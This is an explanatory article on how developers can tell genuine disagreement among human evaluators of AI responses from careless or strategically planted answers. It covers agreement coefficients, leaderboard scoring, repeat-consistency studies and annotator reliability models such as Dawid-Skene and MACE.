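# Telling genuine disagreement among evaluators from careless or manipulated answers

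## Why evaluators of AI systems give different answers

Developers of AI systems rely on people, called evaluators, to judge what those systems produce. Evaluators include paid workers on crowdsourcing sites, specialists under contract and visitors to public websites. The item they judge can be one text, one conversation or a pair of AI responses to the same question. Depending on the task, evaluators give a rating, such as a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, assign a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or choose between two responses.

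Evaluators who see the same item often give different answers. They may hold different values or know different things. One may not have read the item, and another may want a particular company's product to win. The recorded answers can look exactly alike in all these cases, but anyone who uses them needs to know the cause in order to keep disagreements over values and discard answers from people who didn't read the item.

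### Where the answers go

People's choices between responses help to train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which response people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. The method was central to the success of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. According to Lambert, human preferences are now used largely for style and other subtle, hard-to-quantify matters, for which no answer key exists.

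Developers use labels to build and test safety filters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, used human judgements to evaluate two such filters. They argue that where users need to agree with a model's decisions, as with toxic language, developers should train and test the model on judgements that represent those users.

Votes also produce public leaderboards. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by mid-2026, according to Arena's company announcement *$100M in eight months*. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears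 in the rankings, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

### Four kinds of answer

Lambert prints two replies to a question about how to sleep better. One is a single sentence of advice, and the other is a long plan with headings and lists. Suppose several evaluators must choose between them.

Evaluators genuinely disagree when they have read the replies and would make the same choices again. For example, one may pick a short reply because they want a quick tip, while another picks a long one because they want a plan. Such disagreement can come from differences in knowledge as well as taste. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) recounts a study of Twitter posts from Chicago in which students saw less aggression than members of the local community, who flagged more posts out of a wish to protect their own neighbourhoods.

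A third evaluator presses the left-hand button without reading, to get to the next task. An answer is careless if it is given without the effort the question needs, whatever the reason. Pressing the same button every time is called fixed answering, and pressing buttons by chance is called random answering. If the site shuffles which reply appears on the left, fixed answering has the same effect on the result as flipping a coin.

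A fourth evaluator works for the company behind the long reply, recognises its formatting and votes for it. This is a strategic answer, one the evaluator doesn't believe but gives for its effect on the result or on their own reward. Strategic answers can also make evaluators agree, so a dataset full of them can look clean. Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 research papers from 2020 to 2025, describe paid workers who suppress their own judgement and give the label they think the client wants, because clients refuse to pay for answers that deviate.

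The last evaluator reads both replies carefully, finds them about equally good and picks the short one. The choice is sincere but arbitrary, because the evaluator could have picked the other reply.

Statisticians divide the same variation along different lines. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement with three possible sources of error:

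label = true value + difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the evaluator + passing noise

The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is a difficult item because its grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be the one that can talk. An evaluator without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up, which is a stable tendency. If someone correctly accepts that Venus is nearer the Sun than the Earth is, then rejects the same claim later in a distracted moment, the inconsistency is passing noise. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues let the true value differ from person to person. The scheme sorts variation by where it arises, regardless of motive, so a company employee who always votes for the company's model and a person who simply likes that model both have a stable tendency.

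Evaluators' genuine views can also change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose by 1.90 points among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a change in who was voting does not explain the rise. The site identifies voters by network address, however, so some of them may be several people sharing a connection. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People seem to have become harder to satisfy while keeping much the same view of which model was better. An evaluator who gives a different rating a year later may therefore have been careful and sincere both times.

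### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two evaluators give the same answer. It is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two evaluators label the same 100 comments and each calls 10 of them toxic. They agree that 5 comments are toxic and 85 are not, and they differ on the other 10, so their agreement is 90%. But two people who each labeled a random 10% of the comments toxic without reading them would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82).

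Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 90% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If each evaluator had called half of the comments toxic, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

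Kraus and Kroll recommend agreement coefficients over plain percentages: Cohen's kappa for two evaluators, Fleiss' kappa for a larger group in which everyone sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when people see different items. These coefficients measure how much evaluators agree, but explaining why they disagree takes other evidence. A kappa of 0.44 can come from two attentive people who draw the line on toxicity in different places, or from one attentive person and one who skims.

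### From votes to scores

Leaderboards need a way to turn millions of separate choices into one ranking. Arena's *FAQ* names the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Each AI model receives a score s, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

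Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A 60% chance for A corresponds to a difference in scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Software then searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Reward models commonly use the same formula, with a score for each response instead of each AI model.

On the chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, a 60/40 split corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, which is large by current standards. In the last full week of November 2026, Arena text scores ran from 1527 for the first model to 1501 for the tenth and 1482 for the thirtieth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site. The 26-point gap between first and tenth means the first model would beat the tenth about 54% of the time. With gaps this small, a modest share of votes unrelated to quality could change the order.

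The formula also gives each model only one score for the whole public. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the fitted scores are the same as if everyone were unsure and leaned slightly towards A.

### From error to information

For a long time, researchers who built datasets for language technology took disagreement as a sign of poor work. They assumed that each item had one correct label, the "ground truth", and took a high agreement coefficient as proof that they had found it. Usually one person labelled more than 90% of the examples, and several people labelled the rest so that the researchers could calculate agreement.

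Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, criticized this practice. Their evidence came from a task in which workers read a medical sentence and said how two highlighted terms were related. One sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another stated that when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some workers chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". The amount of disagreement showed how clearly each sentence expressed the relation, which is useful to know before training a model on that sentence.

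Aroyo and Welty also found that longer instructions made annotators agree more but did not improve their labels, because the rules pushed people into choices they did not believe. Medical specialists were no more accurate than the crowd of lay workers, scoring 79% across all the relations against the crowd's 81%. The specialists tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not state them, while the lay workers read more literally.

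Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold, and often they can. The essay contrasts researchers who resolve variation, by taking the majority answer or dropping contested items, with those who embrace it and train models on the whole spread of answers.

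Both camps need a way to recognise bad answers. Aroyo and Welty acknowledge that disagreement may mean an unclear sentence or a worker who "is not doing a good job". Plank distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention, and says that telling them apart is important and largely overlooked. Kraus and Kroll object to keeping every answer because some noise is always present. They would use the type of task to decide whether disagreement is error. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement there is error. Identifying sexist language draws on personal experience, so reasonable people will differ. But this rule doesn't identify which answers come from careless workers on tasks where reasonable people differ.

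High agreement doesn't guarantee sound classifications either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university team that wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. The coders agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The way researchers handle disagreement among evaluators has changed less than the arguments about how to handle it. Munir and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers still commonly treat disagreement as noise to remove, though they base this on a thematic reading rather than a count.

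### One split, three causes

Suppose a team shows many people the same two responses, A and B, and records one choice from each person, and 60% choose A. This result is hard to interpret because at least three different populations could have produced it.

| Who answered | Choices of A per 100 people | What the careful, honest people think |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B | 60 | Divided, 60 to 40 |
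| 20 careful people all prefer A, and 80 flip a coin | 20 + 40 = 60 | Unanimous for A |
| 80 honest people divide evenly, and 20 planted voters choose A | 40 + 20 = 60 | Evenly divided |

Measuring agreement does not distinguish the three publics. In every row, the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Chance agreement is also 0.52, because it is calculated from the same 60/40 shares, so a chance-corrected coefficient is zero for all three. A fourth public would produce the same figures if everyone in it found the responses about equally good and each person had a 60% chance of choosing A.

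In general, let c be the share of careful, honest people and q the fraction of them who prefer A. Let g be the share who flip a coin and v the share of planted voters, so that c + g + v = 1. Then:

share choosing A = c × q + g/2 + v

The team observes only the 60% figure, which depends on three independent unknowns. Collecting a million more answers would estimate that figure more precisely but leave its causes just as uncertain.

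The right decision differs from row to row. If the public is divided, a developer who trains a chatbot towards A disappoints 40% of users and might do better to let people choose a style. If most people answered at random, A is clearly the better response, and the 60% badly understates its lead. If the extra votes for A were planted, A has no real lead.

Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, presents a leaderboard from the data company Scale that breaks down preferences by age, country and language. ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied with both Claude and Gemini among those over 50. These differences may well be genuine, but more random answering in one age group would also shrink a lead until it looked like a tie. A reversal, with one group preferring ChatGPT and another preferring Gemini, would be harder to explain that way, because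 random answers narrow a lead but do not, on average, reverse it. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, sort poor votes into apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary ones, and describe apathetic votes as "often indistinguishable from arbitrary votes".

To separate the causes, a team needs more than one answer per person on one item. It can check the same person's answers to other items, since someone who answers at random will also do badly on pairs where one response is plainly worse; statistical models of reliability build on this. It can look at behaviour, such as a reading time of two seconds or a burst of votes from one network. It can ask for reasons. It can also change the incentives, for instance by paying more for honest answers, which ought to alter careless and strategic answers but not genuine ones. Finally, it can ask the same question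 again. People who prefer A should mostly choose A a second time, while those who answer at random will contradict themselves about half the time. Voters planted to favour A will also choose it again, so repetition can miss them.

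## Asking the same person twice

When evaluators answer the same question twice, populations that looked identical after one answer can come apart. Take the four publics from the earlier example, in which 60 of every 100 people chose response A. If nobody remembers their earlier answer, the pairs of answers look like this:

| Who answered | A both times | B both times | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
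| 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 careful people prefer A, and 80 flip a coin | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 honest people divide evenly, and 20 planted voters choose A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A | 36 | 16 | 48 |

Asking the same people twice reveals the coin-flippers, but the public with planted voters still looks exactly like the divided one. Repeat consistency measures how often an evaluator gives the same answer again, or how close the two answers are. It therefore tests whether an answer has a stable basis, which may be a genuine view or a plan to promote a company's model.

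### How much of the disagreement lasts

Suppose a large group rates one item from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a variance of 400. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical rating is about 20 points from the mean. Part of that spread comes from people seeing the item differently. The rest is noise, because the same person would have given a somewhat different number on another day.

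To measure the noise, researchers ask everyone to rate the item again and subtract each person's new rating from the old one. A lasting view affects both ratings equally, so it cancels out. What remains is the noise in one rating minus the noise in the other. The variances of two independent quantities add up even when one is subtracted from the other, so:

variance of the difference = 2 × variance of the noise

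If the differences between each person's two answers have a variance of 300, the noise in a single answer has a variance of 150. Lasting differences between people account for the other 250 of the original variance of 400, or 62.5%.

The calculation assumes that the noise in the two ratings is unrelated and that nobody's view changed in between. People who remember their earlier number and repeat it also repeat its noise. If the noise in the two ratings has a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is only 2 × (1 − r) times the variance of the noise. With r = 0.4, the same observed variance of 300 would mean a noise variance of 250, and lasting differences would make up 37.5% of the spread instead of 62.5%. A real change of mind inflates the noise estimate, because the formula counts the change as noise. People are more likely to remember their first rating after a short gap and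 to change their minds during a long one, so no interval rules out both problems.

When answers are categories, the rate of disagreement can replace the variance. If noise were the only source of disagreement, evaluators would contradict their own earlier answers as often as they contradict each other's. So the share of disagreement due to noise is the rate at which evaluators disagree with themselves divided by the rate at which they disagree with each other.

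In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) paid online workers to label 50 texts in each of four tasks, then asked them to label the same texts again two weeks later. Sixteen people finished both rounds. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Task | Same person agrees with themselves | Two people agree | Share of disagreement that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
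| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 19% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another (entailment)? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 34% |
| Does a phrase refer to something (anaphora)? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 18% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 23% |

On these numbers, roughly three-quarters of the apparent disagreement between people came from individuals changing their own answers. The share that persisted was largest for entailment, which researchers have usually treated as a matter of fact. It was smaller for offensiveness, which they have treated as a matter of opinion. But the sample is small. Abercrombie and colleagues also chose texts on which earlier evaluators had disagreed, so ordinary texts would probably produce steadier answers.

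They also proposed a way to interpret the two kinds of agreement together. If people repeat their own answers but disagree with each other, that suggests differing perspectives. If both kinds of agreement are low, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. To test the scheme, two trained researchers marked the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They barely agreed with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47), and their marks were not significantly related to the agreement figures. The scheme is still a plausible way to think about a whole dataset, but nobody has shown that it can classify a single text.

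Few researchers collect repeat answers from the same evaluator. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well evaluators agreed with themselves. In most of those studies, evaluators answered the repeated question within the same session. Two teams varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the gap grew.

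Careful people can also give inconsistent answers when a task is open to interpretation. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert, who had devised the labels, did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries mostly stayed the same, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73 between rounds, but the labels changed a great deal, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths the expert often began the same label one step earlier or later than before, a much smaller change than the low kappas imply. Three rounds with one expert are weak evidence about people in general.

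*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses evaluators' consistency to correct the scores of AI classifiers. The method estimates how consistent each evaluator is, removes the noise from their answers, and compares the classifier's output with each person's stable opinion. This lowered one toxicity classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the noise removed, the low score reflects lasting disagreement, because no single verdict can satisfy people who hold opposite views. *ARTICLE*, a 2025 framework from the Rochester Institute of Technology and George Mason University, uses consistency to assess evaluators rather than classifiers. It estimates each evaluator's consistency with a language model, so that dataset builders can keep sincere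 dissenters and drop poor workers.

### One truth or many

Lasting differences can still be mistakes. The measurement model of Chew and colleagues, which adds item difficulty, an evaluator's stable tendency and passing noise to a true value, gives each evaluator a separate truth for each item when people may legitimately differ:

evaluator's truth for the item = shared truth + that evaluator's personal deviation

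Suppose two people label remarks as offensive or not. If one always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does, they have different personal truths. But if both think sarcasm is offensive and one regularly misses it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss," that person's labels are just as stable but wrong by their own standard. Asking them again isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because both people would give the same labels. The problem is worse with only one answer per item, because personal deviation is then mixed up with passing noise.

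Chew and colleagues tried the model on VariErr, a dataset in which four evaluators labelled 500 sentence pairs for entailment, explained their labels, and two months later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. They defined an error in two ways, as a label that differs from the consensus (shared truth) and as a label whose explanation the same evaluator later rejects (individual truths).

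The apparent source of errors depended on how an error was defined. Under a shared truth, error rates varied more between items than between evaluators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30, in log-odds). Under individual truths, they varied greatly between evaluators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). The odds of an error against the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, for which the evaluators had accepted more than one label. This is partly because ambiguity and the consensus were measured from the same judgements. It is more telling that the odds of people rejecting their own explanation were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Evaluators who disagreed with the majority on these items mostly stood by their reasoning two months later.

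To decide between one truth and many, Chew and colleagues look at who accepts whose explanations:

log-odds of acceptance = average + item + author + judge + pairing of author and judge

If the variance between items is much larger than all the others, people share one standard and find some items hard. People hold different standards, and some of them regularly agree with each other, if the variances between authors and between pairings are much larger than the variance between items. For VariErr, the variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better.

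The result looks mixed by their own rule. Items vary far more than authors or pairings do. The largest figure is for the judges, but it shows that some people are stricter than others about accepting any explanation, and they can be stricter without reading the sentences differently. Four evaluators are also too few to estimate how much people vary, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may agree regularly because they use the same shortcut. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which uses the same data, does support stable habits. It reports only moderate agreement between any two of the evaluators (kappas of 0.31 to 0.41), with one favouring "neutral" and another "contradiction".

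The study's two "trials" are two ways of scoring a single answer, one by the label alone and one that also takes the explanation into account. Nobody labelled the same pair twice, so the study also doesn't measure passing noise in the ordinary sense.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

Survey researchers faced this problem long before chatbot developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, and later researchers suggested that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the pattern of answers.

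Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers who train chatbots on human preferences debate how to combine those preferences without checking that people's answers express any. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, but evaluators also have to judge political neutrality, harm and emotional support.

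One paper sorts responses into four types and illustrates them with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. It reports 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the person answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
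| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though possibly an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 | 1 |

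Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, treat constructed preferences with caution, fix the task that produced the artifacts, and train models on the genuine preferences. The single genuine case doesn't mean that genuine preferences are rare in PRISM, because the sample contains only people who contradicted themselves.

The researchers sorted the cases by judging their content. They reasoned that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But someone clicking carelessly could also have rated "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The differing scores could even be considered answers, because people in PRISM rate replies during a conversation, and the researchers matched the prompt, reply and model but not the earlier conversation. For example, "You're welcome" may deserve a higher score after good advice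 than after bad.

It is also unclear how common such contradictions are. In one place, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 20% of pairs of ratings on nearly identical PRISM content (136 of 683) differed by 15 points or more. In another, they report 55% (24,138 of 43,933), using the same threshold for similarity.

Ghafouri and colleagues used their other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), to test the effect of wording. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. An evaluator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a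 reworded version. The average rating also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so some of the change was common to the group and would not cancel out with more evaluators.

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these answers as constructed preferences, formed from whichever words caught the evaluator's eye. That interpretation assumes the paired questions are equivalent, as one researcher judged them to be. One pair consisted of a question about what degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs hold and another about where its chief executive went to college. Both questions are harmless, but they differ in meaning.

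### Similar items are not repeats

Most datasets contain no repeated questions. As a substitute, Ghafouri and colleagues propose an inconsistency ratio, which they calculated for both PRISM and PluriHarms. For PluriHarms, three language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and a request counted towards a theme only if all three agreed. For each evaluator who had rated at least five requests in a theme, the researchers calculated the variance of those ratings. They then drew random sets of the same size from everything that person had rated and averaged the variances of the sets:

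inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets

They take a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, since the person treats requests on the theme more uniformly than a random collection of requests. They take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each original request, ranging from entirely benign to plainly harmful, then picked mostly borderline ones and kept at most two versions of each original. A careful evaluator should rate such requests differently.

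An invented example shows how far this can mislead. A theme contains five requests, two of them worse than the other three. A strict evaluator rates all five 100, and gives 0 only to a few innocuous requests elsewhere. A lenient evaluator rates the two worse requests 100 and the other three 0. Each evaluator follows a fixed rule and would repeat their own ratings exactly tomorrow. The strict evaluator's ratings don't vary within the theme, so the ratio is 0. The lenient evaluator's ratings within the theme have a variance of 3,000. If this evaluator gives 100 to a fifth of all requests and 0 to the rest, the random sets have an average variance of about 1,600, and the ratio is about 1.9.

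This weakens the main finding. Evaluators in the lower half by ratio rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than those in the upper half, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent people are more permissive, but lenient people who apply a firm rule could produce the same correlation. In their statistical model, the ratio's variance between themes was also more than four times its variance between evaluators (0.036 against 0.008), so the ratio seems to depend more on the material than on the person.

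Filtering out inconsistent evaluators affects training data less than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues obtained the verdicts by repeatedly drawing five evaluators and calling a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of evaluators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts, although only the 17 changes come from filtering out inconsistent evaluators.

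The 13 points are the gap between two equal halves, so dropping one half moves the overall average about half as far, or 6.6 points. Some of the 17 flips would probably have happened anyway, because removing half the evaluators at random can also change a verdict when so many requests are borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

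Their most useful result may be that the ratios in both datasets formed a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad evaluators. Someone who answered everything at random would have a ratio near 1, so a large group of such people should have produced a bump there, though a few could go unnoticed among lenient evaluators. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. A team that wants to exclude people by their ratio therefore has no natural cutoff and no simple way to screen them in advance.

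### What repeated questions miss

An evaluator who always gives the same answer, such as 4 out of 5, will be perfectly consistent on repeated items, and so will look more reliable than someone who thinks each time. When evaluators compare pairs of responses, swapping the two sides on the second showing partly solves this, because someone who always presses the left-hand button will then pick the other response. Swapping doesn't help with ratings, where a team has to check whether the evaluator ever rates good items differently from bad ones.

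Two people who each answer consistently may also interpret the same question differently. When asked how helpful a reply is, one may judge how informative it is and the other how emotionally supportive it is. The variance calculation counts the gap between them as a lasting difference, even though they might agree entirely once someone explained what "helpful" was supposed to mean. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understand the criteria and testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups.

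Honest indecision can also be mistaken for carelessness. A person who leans towards A and would choose it 75% of the time gives the same answer twice in only 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²), not far above the 50% expected from someone answering at random. If most people change their answer on the same pair, the two responses are probably close in quality. If one person keeps changing answers on pairs where everyone else is consistent, carelessness is more likely, and paying that person more for careful work might show whether lack of effort was the problem.

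Judging individuals by their consistency takes many repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, so that each person answers at least 15 to 20 items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. Suppose a team repeats 20 two-way choices and excludes anyone who gives the same answer both times on 12 or fewer. It will miss 13% of people who answer at random and exclude 10% of people whose true consistency is 75%. If 10 of 100 evaluators answer at random and the other 90 are 75% consistent, the team will exclude about 9 from each group.

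With 100 repeats and a cut-off at 62, both error rates fall below 1%. That many repeats per person is affordable when a few evaluators each rate many items. In one of Ghafouri and colleagues' examples, five evaluators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per person and adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. A crowdworker who labels a few dozen items can't supply that many repeats.

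## Models that estimate who is reliable

Most crowdworkers never see the same item twice, but each item usually goes to several workers. A reliability model uses this overlap to jointly estimate each evaluator's reliability and each item's correct label, without an answer key.

We need the correct labels to count each evaluator's mistakes, but to estimate those labels we need to know how much weight to give each evaluator's answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from a guess and improved the two estimates in turn. They studied errors in patient records, where a patient's "true" answer is often unavailable.

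### An error table for each evaluator

Suppose five people label six comments toxic (T) or harmless (H).

| Comment | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan | Eva | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | H | T |
| 2 | T | T | T | H | T | T |
| 3 | H | H | H | T | T | H |
| 4 | H | H | H | T | H | H |
| 5 | H | H | H | H | T | H |
| 6 | H | H | T | T | T | T |

The method takes the majority answers as its first guess, so comments 1, 2 and 6 start out as toxic. It uses these guesses to build an error table for each evaluator, which gives the chance of each answer for each true label. With so few comments, a count of 0 out of 3 doesn't show that the evaluator never makes that mistake, so this example adds one imaginary answer of each kind. Two out of three then becomes (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

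| Evaluator | Chance of answering "toxic" if the comment is toxic | Chance of answering "toxic" if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dan, Eva | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The method now uses these tables to revise the labels. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by the chance of each evaluator's answer if that label is true. Half of the comments are toxic on the first guess, so for comment 6 the two products are:

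toxic: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.023

harmless: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.023

Dan and Eva call 60% of comments toxic whatever the comments are like, so their answers contribute the same factors to both lines and cancel out. Comment 6, which had a 3–2 vote for "toxic", is now equally likely to be toxic or harmless. In the second round, the method recalculates the error tables, counting comment 6 as half toxic and half harmless and weighting the other comments by their new probabilities. Carla's record gets worse, Ana's and Ben's improve, and the chance that comment 6 is harmless rises to 76%, then to 87% in the third round. The rounds continue until the figures settle.

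*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example in which two evaluators choose one label, a more accurate third chooses another, and the model gives the third evaluator's label an 89% chance of being correct. The probability is that high partly because this label is four times as common as the other. If both were equally common, the same error rates would give 66%, which still overturns the majority.

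An error table also makes biased evaluators useful. Someone who calls far too many comments toxic will often disagree with colleagues, but their "harmless" answers are strong evidence. Simple agreement scores would give this person a low rating and lose this information.

### Trying or not trying

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, replaced the full error table with a simpler account of behaviour. On each item, an evaluator tries with probability θ (theta) and then always gives the true label. Otherwise the evaluator ignores the item and draws an answer from a personal careless pattern, ξ (xi), which might be "always the first option" or "any option with equal chance". So:

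P(answer a when the truth is t) = θ × [a = t] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

The bracket is 1 if the answer matches the truth and 0 if it doesn't. Someone with θ = 0.7 who presses "toxic" whenever they aren't trying will label every toxic comment correctly and call 30% of the harmless ones toxic. With five possible labels, MACE needs five numbers per evaluator, while a full error table needs 20. Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that people who try are sometimes wrong, but they wanted a model simple enough to avoid overfitting.

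They tested it on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers, including entailment and the order of events. The estimated θ correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of items each worker got right. Each worker's average kappa with other workers correlated less well with that share, at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The labels improved only slightly over majority voting, because most workers were good. Accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on entailment, and on one task it didn't rise.

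In simulations with many bad workers, MACE needed fewer good workers than majority voting did to recover the correct labels. Random answers were generally easier to overcome than fixed ones, because workers who always press the first button agree with each other.

The most accurate version of MACE starts by assuming that evaluators try either nearly always or hardly ever. This may suit workers who click through a factual task for money, but it fits less well with the continuous spread of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in chatbot and harm ratings.

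### Being wrong and being uninformative

A low accuracy score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is careless. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define a spammer as an evaluator whose answers are independent of the true label. For two labels, they measure how far an evaluator is from that condition:

score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Sensitivity is the share of toxic comments the evaluator calls toxic, and specificity is the share of harmless comments they call harmless. Suppose 90% of the comments are harmless. Someone who answers "harmless" every time is 90% accurate but has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so they score 0. Someone who gets 80% of each kind right is only 80% accurate but scores 0.36. With two labels, the quantity inside the brackets equals MACE's θ, so the two methods rank people the same way unless someone is wrong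 more often than right.

The methods differ in how they treat an evaluator who is always wrong. Such an evaluator scores a perfect 1, because anyone who knows about the habit can reverse the answers. Dawid and Skene's method does this automatically, through the error table. In MACE, θ can't fall below 0, so the same person looks careless.

Reversing adversarial evaluators' answers works only while such evaluators are rare. As Passonneau and Carpenter point out, if there are too many, the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". Swapping every inferred label and every error table leaves the evaluators' answers exactly as probable as before, so the data alone can't determine which version is right. In practice, the choice rests on the assumption that most people are honest.

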